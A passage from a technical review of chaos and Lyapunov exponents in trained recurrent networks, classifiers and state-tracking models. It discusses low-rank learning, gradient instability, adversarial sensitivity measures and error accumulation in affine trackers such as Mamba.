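Gradient descent could change every weight, but the weight change ΔW had a low effective rank. A rank-one matrix u vᵀ pushes the network's state along the direction u in proportion to its activity along the direction v. A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such terms. In these networks, the largest 2 to 10 terms of ΔW, out of a possible 256, were enough to bring the error below 5 percent of its initial value.

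ΔW was also small. The size of W₀ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is √N g, or 14.4 for 256 units and g = 0.9. The size of ΔW doesn't grow with N, so ΔW is smaller relative to W₀ in a larger network. ΔW gets smaller as g increases.

A small ΔW can solve the task because it works together with the particular random weights it was trained with. Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW unchanged. Shuffling keeps g exactly the same, but performance got much worse unless the initial weights were very weak.

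They explained this with a linear network that learns to turn a constant input into a chosen output. To a first approximation, the learned change is proportional to

Bᵀ w mᵀ Bᵀ, with B = (I − W₀)⁻¹,

where m and w are the input and readout vectors. This matrix has rank one, but it contains W₀ through B. The random weights amplify the effect of the change, so a network with g = 0.6 needs a ΔW only 64 percent as large as a network that starts with no recurrent weights, and learns it in 41 percent of the time. The findings also extended to an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and forgets, trained on a language task.

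### How one added term moves an eigenvalue

The simplest model of such a trained network is a random matrix plus a low-rank one, which *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) analyses. In a random network of 1,000 continuous-time units with g = 0.5, the typical weight is 0.5/√1000, or about 0.0158. The eigenvalues fill a disk of radius 0.5, so disturbances of the silent state fade at a rate of at least 0.5 in the long run.

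Adding 0.0015 to every weight raises the typical weight by less than half a percent, so g estimated from the typical weight would be 0.502. But the added matrix multiplies the vector of all ones by 1,000 × 0.0015, or 1.5. One eigenvalue of the network therefore jumps to about 1.5, while the others stay in the disk. This makes the silent state unstable, with a growth rate of 0.5. The network then settles into one of two fixed patterns, with most units positive or most units negative, rather than becoming chaotic.

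The effect of a term u vᵀ can also depend on the random matrix J. An eigenvalue μ outside the disk must satisfy

1 = v·u/μ + v·Ju/μ² + v·J²u/μ³ + ….

If u and v are independent of J, only the first term matters in a large network. Suppose instead that u has length 1 and that v points along Ju and has length 2.88. Then v·u is almost zero, but Ju has length 0.5, so v·Ju is 2.88 × 0.5, or 1.44. This gives μ² = 1.44, and two eigenvalues appear at about 1.2 and −1.2. Silence is again unstable, even though the size of the weight matrix has grown by less than 2 percent. Shuffling the entries of J makes v·Ju almost zero as well, so both eigenvalues return to the disk and silence becomes stable again, although g and the added term haven't changed. If g were 0.9, a v of length 1.6 would have the same effect, because Ju would have length 0.9 and v·Ju would still be 1.44.

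### Learning that ends chaos at a fixed g

A rank-one term can also remove chaos from a network whose g is well above 1. Vaidya (2026) derived a mean-field theory of this process in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*. In this model, the network's output feeds back to all units through fixed random weights, and training changes only the readout weights. The readout and feedback together add a rank-one term to the recurrent weights, and this term grows as the network learns to produce a constant output.

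At the start, a network with g = 1.3 is chaotic. As its output grows, the feedback gives each unit a steadier input and moves many of them onto flatter parts of the tanh curve. The chaotic fluctuations vanish when

g² ⟨φ′(h)²⟩ = 1,

where φ′(h) is again the slope of the tanh curve. Vaidya points out that the 1988 theory contains the same condition. At g = 1.3, the mean squared slope has to fall to 0.59, which happens when the output has reached only a fifth of its target. The learning rate affects when the network gets there, but not the output at which chaos ends. In simulations with 5,000 units, 33 runs agreed well with the theory once Vaidya aligned them in time, because learning took off after a different delay in each run.

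In most trained networks, training also changes the recurrent weights. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a parameter that sets how much learning restructures these weights. At one extreme they stay random, as in reservoir computing. As the parameter increases, a nonlinear network's activity changes from chaotic and high-dimensional to ordered and low-dimensional, and the ordered networks keep producing the right pattern for longer than the training period. Among networks trained to reproduce a macaque's muscle activity during reaching, those that best matched recordings from the animal's motor cortex had relatively little restructuring.

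### Stability along one trajectory

A trained network can be stable on one trajectory and chaotic on others. Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, showed this with ten 800-unit networks at g = 1.8. A 50-millisecond input pulse started each network on a chaotic trajectory. Laje and Buonomano recorded the first two seconds of this trajectory without noise, then trained the recurrent weights to make the network reproduce its own recorded activity from different starting states.

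They estimated Lyapunov exponents by following small disturbances, both after the trained pulse and after a second pulse that they did not use in training:

| Stretch of activity | Mean exponent before training (per second) | Mean exponent after training (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds after the trained pulse | 7.12 | 0.05 |
| Two seconds after the other pulse | 7.29 | 3.05 |
| Seconds 8 to 10, trained pulse | not given | 2.75 |
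| Seconds 8 to 10, other pulse | not given | 2.27 |

At a rate of 7.12 per second, a disturbance that stayed small enough would grow to about 1.5 million times its original size in two seconds. At 0.05 per second, it would grow by about 10 percent in the same time. Disturbances to the trained trajectory stopped growing in nine of the ten networks. Outside the trained window, eight of the ten networks were still chaotic and the other two repeated a cycle.

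Training reduced divergence everywhere, even after the other pulse, where the exponent fell by more than half, to 3.05 per second. At that rate, a disturbance still grows about 450-fold in two seconds. The same amount of noise that left the trained trajectory intact made the other one unrepeatable. Laje and Buonomano describe the trained stretch as a "stable transient channel" leading to the chaotic attractor.

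No single exponent describes such a network. An exponent averaged over a long run would mostly reflect the chaos after the two-second trained window that matters for the task, while one measured only within that window would miss what happens when an input sends the network onto an untrained trajectory. The trained trajectory withstood continuous random noise in all 800 units, with an amplitude of about 0.7 percent of a unit's total incoming weight. Laje and Buonomano did not search for the smallest change to the pulse that would put the network on an untrained trajectory, and its size can't be inferred from the trained trajectory's exponent.

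### Why an oscillator has an exponent of zero

Engelken and colleagues also measured Lyapunov exponents in trained networks. They started with a chaotic 200-unit network at g = 1.5 and trained it to produce a sine wave without input. They used FORCE, which repeatedly corrects the readout while the output feeds back into the network. After training, the largest exponent was zero and the attractor had a dimension of one.

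The largest exponent is zero here because the network's state goes around a closed loop, although a zero value normally suggests the edge of chaos. If a disturbance moves the state slightly forward along the loop, the disturbed copy stays ahead by the same amount of time, because nothing in the network restores the original timing. The distance between the two copies neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so the exponent for this direction is zero. Disturbances in every other direction die out as the state returns to the loop.

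At the edge of chaos, a slight increase in g makes the largest exponent positive, but the oscillator's largest exponent stays at exactly zero after any small change to the weights, as long as the stable loop survives. The oscillator's zero exponent is therefore not evidence that training has tuned the network to a critical point. Any network without input whose activity never settles has a neutral direction, with an exponent of zero, although in a chaotic network this exponent is not the largest.

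The neutral direction matters for input changes because their effects on the phase add up. If a small push advances the oscillator by one millisecond each cycle, the oscillator will be a tenth of a second ahead after 100 cycles. A robot that has to step at a particular moment could then fail, even though no disturbance grew exponentially.

The training method also affects the exponents. Engelken and colleagues trained 500-unit networks to respond to an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency, using three methods:

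- FORCE adds only a rank-one term to the recurrent weights.
- Full-FORCE, which DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues (2018) introduced in *full-FORCE*, changes the whole matrix so that each unit follows a target supplied by a second network.
- Backpropagation through time, the standard method in machine learning, changes the recurrent and readout weights by gradient descent on the output error.

Of the three training methods, full-FORCE produced the most negative largest Lyapunov exponent, averaged over ten networks. These networks had no neutral direction, because the pulse marks a definite time. All three methods started from g = 1.5, so the difference could not have been predicted from g. Engelken and colleagues also note that trained networks often have several stable responses.

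### Why gradients and chaos conflict

Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in a parameter θ would change the error. In a recurrent network, a parameter acts at every step, and later Jacobians carry each effect forward. If L(t) is the error at step t, its derivative is

∂L(t)/∂θ = Σ ∂L(t)/∂h(t) · J(t−1) ··· J(r) · ∂h(r)/∂θ, summed over r = 1, …, t,

where the last factor is the direct effect of the parameter on the state at step r. The products of Jacobians are the same ones that define the Lyapunov exponent. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, the typical effect of a parameter change 100 steps earlier is about 22,000 times its original size. With an exponent of −0.1, it is less than a ten-thousandth.

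In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved theorems linking a network's dynamics to its gradients for the common recurrent architectures. If the network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, its gradients stay bounded however long the sequence is. If it has a chaotic attractor, the gradients diverge as the sequence gets longer, for almost every starting state that leads to that attractor.

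Enormous gradients make training erratic, so training on long sequences probably tends to produce networks that aren't chaotic. This is an inference, since the theorems describe gradients and not the networks that training produces. An exception is a network that has to imitate a chaotic system, such as the Lorenz equations, because it must itself be chaotic. Mikhaeil and colleagues kept the gradients under control in this case by occasionally replacing the network's state during training with one derived from the data. Each replacement cuts the product of Jacobians short, and the system's Lyapunov exponents indicate how often to make one. Ordinary training can also create instability, as it does in some looped reasoning models.

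On short tasks, initial chaos may not hinder learning. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 500 networks with initial g between 0 and 3 to memorise a point on a circle and reproduce it after a delay. Gradient descent quickly made the chaotic networks stable. Whatever their initial g, the networks typically ended up with a ring of resting states, which can store any point on the circle.

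Hazelden and colleagues found that networks with large initial g learned faster. Schuessler and colleagues had found that learning sped up with increasing g only until the network became chaotic, and then slowed down. The results may differ because the two experiments used different tasks. Hazelden and colleagues explain their result by the number of directions in which a weight update can correct the activity. This number can't exceed the combined dimension of the inputs and the activity, which is small in a quiet network and larger in a chaotic one. Networks that started with larger g still had higher-dimensional activity after training.

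Gradients can vanish as well as explode, so very negative exponents should also hurt performance on tasks that require a long memory. Vogt and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in LSTMs. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace*, using 60 combinations of learning rate and dropout (randomly switching units off during training). The networks whose largest exponent was closest to zero, and which were therefore nearest the edge of chaos, made the best predictions on unseen text. In a second task, predicting motion-capture data, the mean of all the exponents best predicted performance, and networks with a higher mean did better.

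The exponents changed most in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and calculating them took about 4 percent of the training time. Vogt and colleagues therefore suggest using them to spot good settings early, although the largest exponent settles more slowly than the mean exponent. They compared the exponents with prediction error on ordinary data but did not test whether the exponents predict the effect of changed inputs.

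### What remains of the random-network theory

Training most clearly breaks the assumption that the weights are independent of each other. Even subtle dependence can affect whether a network is chaotic. *From Chaos to Coherence* (2025) studies random networks with correlations among the weights along closed loops of three or more connections. Strong correlations of this kind suppress chaos and produce fixed or oscillating activity instead.

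Training also breaks a symmetry. In the continuous-time random network, reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally likely network with the same statistical behavior. Engelken and colleagues show that the Lyapunov exponents therefore come in pairs that average −1. Reversing the signs of a trained network's weights generally changes its dynamics greatly, so there is no reason to expect its exponents to form such pairs.

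The assumption that the trajectory is typical also fails, at least in networks like those of Laje and Buonomano, where the trained trajectory's Lyapunov exponent differs from that of a typical trajectory.

The mean-field method can still work if most of the weight matrix stays random. Vaidya treats the learned structure separately and averages over the rest, as do Clark and colleagues. In Vaidya's model, the condition g²⟨φ′(h)²⟩ = 1 still marks the end of chaos, but the average ⟨φ′(h)²⟩ depends on what the network has learned, so g alone no longer determines whether the network is chaotic.

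Other recent theories describe training without involving chaos. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, find a transition in fully trained networks at the point where the learning signal outweighs the randomness of the weights. Below this point, recurrent networks behave just like feedforward ones on tasks typical of feedforward networks, while above it only the recurrent networks develop related internal representations at different time steps. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) shows that weights can store traces of earlier training in directions that do not affect the error. Two networks that do a task equally well may therefore have different weights and possibly respond differently to inputs outside the task.

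These theories mostly cover networks of identical units doing simple tasks. For a trained agent with gates, several layers and varied inputs, no formula gives the exponent from the initial g, so researchers have to measure it.

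## Do finite-time exponents find the weak inputs of trained classifiers?

Most researchers who measure exponents in trained networks to learn about their inputs have used classifiers without recurrence. These classifiers pass an image through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and output a score for each class. The experiments mostly test how well the exponent measures sensitivity, but not in recurrent agents, which reuse the same weights and receive new input at every step.

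Classifiers are a favourable case for the exponent, though, because the input is the starting state, so changing the input is the same as disturbing the state. In a recurrent network, the two are different. If exponents miss the inputs an attacker can exploit in a classifier, they will probably miss them in a recurrent agent too.

### Layers as time steps

The finite-time exponent used for recurrent networks also applies directly to classifiers, with L layers in place of T steps. The product of the layers' Jacobians is the input–output Jacobian, and if σ is its largest singular value, the exponent is λ = (1/L) ln σ. For example, if σ = 5 at some input to a 16-layer network, a small change to that input grows at most fivefold, and the exponent there is about 0.10.

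L is fixed for a given network, so ranking inputs by λ gives the same order as ranking them by σ. If the network has only one output, the Jacobian has a single row, the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and σ is the length of that gradient. In that case, the exponent adds no information beyond the gradient's length.

Some papers on adversarial examples use the term "Lyapunov exponent" for a different quantity. *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations* (Prabhu, Desai and Whaley, 2018) treats an image's pixels, read in order, as a time series and computes the exponents of that series, so they do not describe the network.

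### Ridges between classes

Storm and colleagues trained tanh networks to separate two classes of points in a plane, with a circle as the boundary. They then calculated the exponent at every point. In narrow, deep networks, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the circle, and the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to it.

The ridge exists because the network has to change its output by about 1 over the short distance between neighbouring training points of opposite classes. The total amplification this requires doesn't depend on the number of layers, so Lλ on the ridge levels off as the network gets deeper.

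A network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units, which classified handwritten digits with 98.88 percent accuracy, showed a similar pattern. Exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger for inputs between digits. The network made more mistakes on test images with larger exponents, and the averaged predictions of several such networks were less certain where exponents were larger.

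Storm and colleagues also followed an adversarial attack that gradually changed a 9 so that the network would read it as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary, and then fell. The direction of the attack was correlated with the direction of greatest stretching. However, the small exponent of the original image was of little use for predicting the larger ones along the path.

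The ridges also fade as networks get wider, because the exponents elsewhere rise to the same level. The width at which this happens increases roughly exponentially with depth. Very wide networks still classify well, so a decision boundary can exist without a ridge. Storm and colleagues suggest that the fading may explain why wider networks resist attacks better, but they did not test this.

### Deriving the ridge for two classes

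*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) works out when large exponents must coincide with a decision boundary. Its simplest model has two equally common classes, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same variance s² in every direction.

The best possible boundary is the plane halfway between the means. Let r be an input's distance from this plane, counted as positive on the side of class 1, and let p be the probability that the input belongs to class 1. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

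ln( p/(1 − p) ) = ( ‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² ) / (2s²) = αr, with α = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖/s².

Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)).

A network that minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, learns to output this probability if it has enough data and is flexible enough. Moving the input parallel to the plane leaves p unchanged, and moving it straight across changes p at the rate

σ = α p (1 − p).

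This is largest when p is one half, exactly at the boundary. A small tanh network that Panahi and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples had a peak of 0.507, close to the theoretical 0.5.

The ridge can disappear if the exponent is measured one step earlier in the network, at the logit, which is the unbounded score that a fixed curve converts into a probability. Under cross-entropy the ideal logit is αr. Its slope is α everywhere, so the exponent is the same at every input and doesn't show where the boundary is.

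If the network instead learns by minimising the squared difference between the logit and targets of −1 and 1, the ideal logit is 2p − 1. Its slope is 2αp(1 − p), which again peaks at the boundary. Both networks make the same decision on every input. With α = 2, the amplification σ is:

| Distance from boundary | Probability | Logit, squared error | Logit, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
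| 1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 2.00 |

Storm and colleagues used squared error in their two-dimensional experiment, which may be part of the reason why they found such clear ridges.

### When the boundary is a minimum

With three classes, even the exponent of the output probabilities can be misleading. Panahi and colleagues placed the three means at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between the first two classes, each of those two has probability a, and the third has 1 − 2a. At the point where all three classes meet, a is one third, and it rises towards one half with distance from that point.

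The direction of greatest stretching is always straight across the boundary, but the amount of stretching peaks at the boundary only if a is above about 0.379. Closer to the meeting point, the exponent has a local minimum at the boundary.

This happens because the third class still has a substantial probability. As an input moves from the boundary into the first class, the outcome depends mainly on how the first class compares with the other two combined. The probabilities change fastest when the first class has a probability of about one half. At a = 0.35, an input reaches that point only after leaving the boundary. A small trained network behaved as predicted, with a minimum at a = 0.35 and a maximum at a = 0.40.

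Near the meeting point, then, an input on the boundary has a smaller exponent than inputs slightly farther from the boundary, even though the slightest push in the right direction can flip its classification.

### Stretching that the readout ignores

Exponents measured at a hidden layer have a further problem, because the readout may not use everything that the layer represents. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden units,

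h₁ = tanh(x₁) and h₂ = tanh(2(x₁ − 1)),

and a readout that uses only h₁. The decision changes at x₁ = 0. There, the hidden layer stretches an input change by a factor of 1.01, nearly all of which reaches the output. At x₁ = 1 the hidden layer stretches it by 2.04, but the part that the readout uses is only 0.42. The hidden exponent is therefore larger at an input where the decision is safer.

This also occurs in trained networks. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test called "two moons". At 19 percent of the test points they assessed, the hidden layer stretched input changes more than at the nearest point on the boundary.

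### Amplification under attack

An exponent describes infinitely small changes, whereas an attacker makes finite ones. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, therefore measured how much networks amplify actual attacks. The susceptibility ratio is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the adversarial perturbation:

ψ = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where f(x) is the network's output for the image x. Kent searched for each perturbation with five steps along the gradient, then averaged the logarithm of the ratio over images and attack sizes.

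The networks had learned to recognise 101 kinds of food in photographs. One was ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. For 32 images and perturbations of size 0.0001, the difference between the original and attacked versions grew 747-fold by the output. Setting 747 equal to e^(18λ) gives an exponent λ of 0.37 per layer.

Both numbers depend on how one measures the size of a change. Kent used the root-mean-square change per component, because an image has far more components than the output. If the images had the common size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the same growth measured in Euclidean length would be only about 19-fold, and the exponent would be 0.16.

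The exponent is also a poor guide to susceptibility when networks differ in depth. The same attack changed the output of ResNet152 slightly more than that of ResNet18, with overall susceptibility ratios of 847 and 781. But ResNet152 has more than eight times as many layers, so dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the number of layers gives it an exponent of only 0.044, compared with 0.37 for ResNet18.

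In Kent's simpler convolutional networks, training increased sensitivity at every depth, but by a much larger factor in the shallow networks. With random weights and random inputs, the ratio rose roughly exponentially with depth, from 0.75 with 2 layers to 109 with 32, much as random-network theory suggests for networks that amplify small differences. After training, and with real photographs as inputs, the ratio was 579 with 2 layers and 3,163 with 32.

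The ratio predicted which networks were vulnerable. Its correlation with accuracy under attacks of size 0.01 was −0.911. Kent attacked only images that all the trained networks had classified correctly, and the networks shared a data set, a loss and a training procedure. Their decision margins may therefore have been similar enough for amplification alone to rank them by vulnerability. This comparison between networks doesn't show that the ratio can identify the weak inputs of a single network.

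### Penalising large exponents

If large exponents cause vulnerability, reducing them during training should help. Researchers have tried this with neural differential equations, which replace the stack of layers with a state that changes continuously. They trained two-dimensional examples on 4,000 points of the two-moons data by minimising

squared error + γ × average of max(λ, 0.05),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and exponents below 0.05 incur no extra cost.

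In one of these examples, penalising the exponent over the whole run lowered it almost everywhere but left the predictions nearly unchanged, because the final linear layer could compensate for the smaller differences. Penalising only the first fifth of the run, when most of the separation between the classes happened, worked better. This removed the ridge around the centre of the plane and widened the band of inputs to which the network gave probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, while the network stayed accurate.

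This wider band, on which the case for a gain in robustness rests, need not make the classifier harder to attack. An attack flips the decision when the probability crosses one half, and widening the band need not move the boundary where that happens. In the two-class Gaussian model, halving the logit doubles the band's width and halves the peak of σ but changes no decisions. The wider band could still help a developer notice a suspicious input, and it makes confident mistakes near the boundary less likely.

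Other researchers have tried to bring exponents close to zero, hoping to keep networks at the edge of chaos. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, examined 80 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All had positive exponents, and those with exponents nearer zero tended to be more accurate. Adding a penalty on the exponent's squared distance from zero improved accuracy on handwritten digits.

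A different method of keeping the exponent near zero had the opposite effect on accuracy. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, alternated ordinary training with a rule that weakened connections into very active units and strengthened connections into inactive ones. The more strongly they applied the rule, the less accurate the network became. An exponent near zero is therefore not enough for high accuracy, which also depends on how the network reaches that exponent.

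*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) provides one of the few comparisons of recurrent models. The most accurate models had exponents close to zero, typically about 0.1. Like the ImageNet comparison, this one concerns accuracy, not resistance to attack.

### What the layers add to a gradient

Exponents calculated layer by layer are more informative than a single gradient length. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) calculated them for checkpoints saved during the training of two small Pythia language models, with 6 and 12 layers. Training eventually made the individual layers more sensitive, but the directions one layer stretched became less aligned with those the next layer stretched, so the models as a whole amplified disturbances only moderately.

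The gradient of the final output would have shown only the moderate total. The layer-by-layer exponents show that this total depends on the misalignment, and a developer can use them to find where in the network the sensitivity arises.

These exponents still don't measure how close an input is to the decision boundary. In the Gaussian model with cross-entropy, inputs at distances 0.01 and 3 from the boundary have the same exponent at the logit. Only the decision margin, which here is the size of the logit, distinguishes them.

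### Dividing the margin by the gradient

Panahi and colleagues define a "linear robustness radius" as the size of the logit divided by the length of its gradient. It estimates how far the input must move to reach the decision boundary if the gradient stays the same. Kent uses a similar estimate, dividing the distance between the output and the nearest decision boundary by the susceptibility ratio. If that distance is 0.47 and the ratio is 25, the estimated radius is 0.019. Kent warns that the true safe radius is considerably smaller, because the ratio is an average and not a worst case.

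We can check the linear estimate in the Gaussian model, where the true distance is r. For the cross-entropy logit, the estimate is αr/α = r, which is exact. For the squared-error logit it is

(2p − 1) / (2αp(1 − p)) = sinh(αr)/α.

With α = 2, this estimate is 1.8 for an input at distance 1 and 13.6 for one at distance 2. It is far too large because the logit is nearly flat at these inputs and gets steeper toward the boundary. The attack on the handwritten 9 had the same problem, since the exponent was small at the start and rose later.

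It also makes one apparent gain in robustness hard to interpret. Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned their two-moons network so that its hidden layer stretched inputs most near the boundary. The median linear radius rose from 0.95 to 2.18, and accuracy stayed at about 97 percent. But the fine-tuning also penalised changes to the original logits to preserve the boundary, so the true distances to the boundary may have grown much less than the estimate, or not at all.

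To guarantee that an attacker cannot change a classifier's decision, one needs an upper limit on the gain throughout the neighbourhood the attacker can reach, and measurements at ordinary inputs cannot provide it. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) shows this for networks that rescale their activity at each layer. In such networks with specially chosen weights, it constructs pairs of inputs that separate exponentially with depth, while ordinary nearby pairs do not.

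## Why can state-tracking models be brittle without being chaotic?

A state-tracking model keeps a running record of something discrete, such as the positions of chess pieces or the values of a program's variables, and updates it with every input. A tiny change to the input should therefore often change the model's answer, whereas an image classifier should normally give the same answer after such a change. If a state-tracking model misreads one chess move, its record of the board will be wrong from then on, even if no disturbance ever grows.

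### One bit that reverses every later answer

The simplest state to track is parity, which is whether a stream of bits has so far contained an even or odd number of ones. A single unit can do it:

h(t) = h(t−1) · (−1)^x(t), starting from h(0) = 1,

where x(t) is the bit at step t. A one reverses the sign of h and a zero leaves it alone, so h is 1 after an even number of ones and −1 after an odd number.

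The Jacobian of this unit is always 1 or −1, so a disturbance to its state never grows or shrinks, and the Lyapunov exponent is zero. But changing one input bit reverses the state, and therefore the answer, at every later step.

Now consider a unit with two stable states:

h(t) = (−1)^x(t) · tanh(2h(t−1)), starting from h(0) = 0.96.

The parity-tracking model's state stays near 0.96 when the parity is even and near −0.96 when it is odd. A small disturbance to the state shrinks about sixfold at every step, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of −1.8, deep in the ordered phase. Yet changing one input bit reverses every later answer. The exponent doesn't measure this sensitivity because it is the rate at which two copies of the model converge or diverge when they receive the same bits.

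A parity model needs this sensitivity because flipping one input bit changes the correct answer. It makes sense to call the model brittle only if its answer changes when the correct answer doesn't, or stays the same when the correct answer changes. The worst-case gain does not distinguish this required sensitivity from errors.

The two units do differ in how they handle errors. Suppose a slightly wrong weight adds 0.01 to the state at every step, and the input is a one followed by zeros. The first unit's state starts near −1 and reaches zero after 100 steps, after which its answer is wrong. The tanh unit pulls its state back toward −0.96 at every step, so the state never gets near zero. It keeps the correct sign for any sequence of bits, as long as the error added at each step stays below about 0.26.

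### Why an affine tracker cannot repair its state

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that a large class of models shares the first unit's weakness. These models use an affine recurrence, in which the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a constant:

h(t) = A(x(t)) h(t−1) + b(x(t)).

In an affine update, A and b can depend on the input but not on the old state. The first parity unit, Mamba, most other state-space models and linear attention all have affine updates. The tanh unit does not, because its slope depends on its state.

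The proof is short. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every possible record as it was, such as two ones in the parity task. Let c_g be the hidden state that stands for record g. Several affine updates in a row amount to a single affine update, so the whole sequence has the effect F(h) = Ah + b. An exact tracker must bring each of these hidden states back to itself, so for any two records g and k,

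A c_g + b = c_g and A c_k + b = c_k.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

A(c_g − c_k) = c_g − c_k.

The matrix therefore leaves the difference between any two of these hidden states unchanged, along with every linear combination of such differences. If an error δ lies in one of these directions, the matrix maps c_g + δ to itself. These are also the directions in which an error can turn one record into another. A matrix that shrank them would pull the hidden states for different records together, making the records indistinguishable.

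An exact affine tracker therefore has an exponent of zero along these directions for every input sequence. Each input turns every difference c_g − c_k into another such difference, and because there are only finitely many of them, their lengths can't grow or shrink in the long run. The zero exponent means that the model can't correct its errors. As in a trained oscillator, it isn't a sign of the edge of chaos.

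A network whose Jacobian depends on its state can avoid the problem. The tanh unit shrinks small differences around 0.96 and −0.96 but doubles them near zero, which keeps the two states apart. Chung and colleagues extended the theorem to models that use several hidden states for the same record, as long as different records have different average hidden states. If two records have the same average, the theorem doesn't apply to the directions that separate them.

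### How long the records stay distinguishable

A trained model makes a small error at every step, and in an affine model nothing removes the part of that error along the separating directions. If these errors consistently point the same way, their sum grows in proportion to time.

Chung and colleagues measure the damage with the ratio

q(t) = R(t) / M(t).

The ratio q = R/M is calculated by running a model on many sequences and grouping its hidden states at step t by the correct answer. R is the average distance from a hidden state to its group's mean, and M is the smallest distance between two group means. Both distances are measured after applying the readout weights to the states. When q is below one half, a typical state is closer to its own group's mean than to any other. If M is 1 and the errors push the output by 0.002 per step, q reaches one half after about 250 steps.

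They trained models on three tasks named after mathematical groups. C2 is parity. C6 is counting modulo 6, like a clock with six hours. S3 is keeping track of three objects as they change places, where the order of the moves matters. Training started with sequences of length 2 and worked up to length 60. Chung and colleagues then tested the models on lengths of 100 to 1,000 and recorded the greatest length at which at least 90 percent of answers were correct. The best one-layer models reached these lengths:

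| Model | Update | C2 | C6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | failed | failed | failed |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 | 100 | failed |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| tanh network | State-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated network | State-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

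"Failed" means the model did not learn the task even at the training lengths. Negative Mamba is a version of Mamba that allows negative decay factors, and Gated DeltaProduct is a form of linear attention. The gates depend only on the current input in one of the two gated networks, and also on the hidden state in the other.

Each entry is the best of 81 training runs, which makes unreliable models look better than they are. The two state-dependent networks reached 1,000 with all three random seeds, whether they had one layer or two. A two-layer token-gated network also reached 1,000 on S3, but its average over three seeds was only 467.

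Parity is a weak test of error correction. In an affine parity tracker, an error changes sign each time the input is 1 but doesn't have to grow, and a readout with only two answers tolerates a large error. If a model represents states as equally spaced points on a circle, an error of 30 degrees is enough to confuse neighbours among the six states of C6, compared with 90 degrees when there are only two states.

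Chung and colleagues also changed only the nonlinear function in one simple network. On S3, tanh, ReLU and three functions based on comparing pairs of numbers all reached 1,000. Two other nonlinear functions, which rescale the whole state vector, failed. Rescaling shrinks or stretches nearly all directions by the same factor, so it can't remove an error without also bringing the records closer together.

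The ratio q was a good guide to when affine models failed on S3. Across 107 training runs, the step at which q passed one half had a correlation of 0.87 with the greatest length the model could handle, both on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy usually held up somewhat beyond that step, and q was typically about 0.97 at the greatest length passed. Some correlation is expected, because a readout must make mistakes once the groups overlap. The result is more informative about the cause of failure, since it shows that many of these models lose the record gradually as errors accumulate. Calculating q requires the correct answers, so a developer could use it in testing but not to monitor a model whose true state is unknown.

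### Growth rates that rank models wrongly

If models lost track of the state because disturbances grow, the models that damp disturbances should track for longest. Chung and colleagues tested this on S3 by adding random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and comparing the disturbed model with an undisturbed copy that received the same inputs. This comparison is almost the same as the one that defines the conditional Lyapunov exponent.

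| Model | Final size of disturbance (initial size = 1) | Measured at step | Greatest S3 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.26 | 60 | failed |
| Mamba-3 | 0.94 | 60 | failed |
| Negative Mamba | 0.47 | 100 | 100 |
| Token-gated network | 400 billion | 500 | 500 |
| tanh network | 0.000005 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated network | 0.00004 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The token-gated network amplified the disturbance by about 5.7 percent per step (an exponent of +0.056). It still tracked three objects for 500 steps because the distances between its records grew along with the errors. The readout picks the highest score, so its choice doesn't change when the distances and errors grow together.

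Mamba damped the disturbance by about 3 percent per step and failed to track S3. Its decay shrinks the differences between records as well as the errors. Its decay factors are also all positive, and earlier work showed that such models can't represent parity, let alone S3. Negative Mamba is a fairer comparison because it can represent parity. It also damped the disturbance, but it tracked S3 only a fifth as far as the token-gated network did.

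The tanh and state-gated networks damped disturbances most strongly and tracked best, so amplification is not an advantage in itself. Tracking depends on whether errors shrink relative to the distance between records, and a growth rate for the whole state doesn't measure that.

### When the input reveals part of the state

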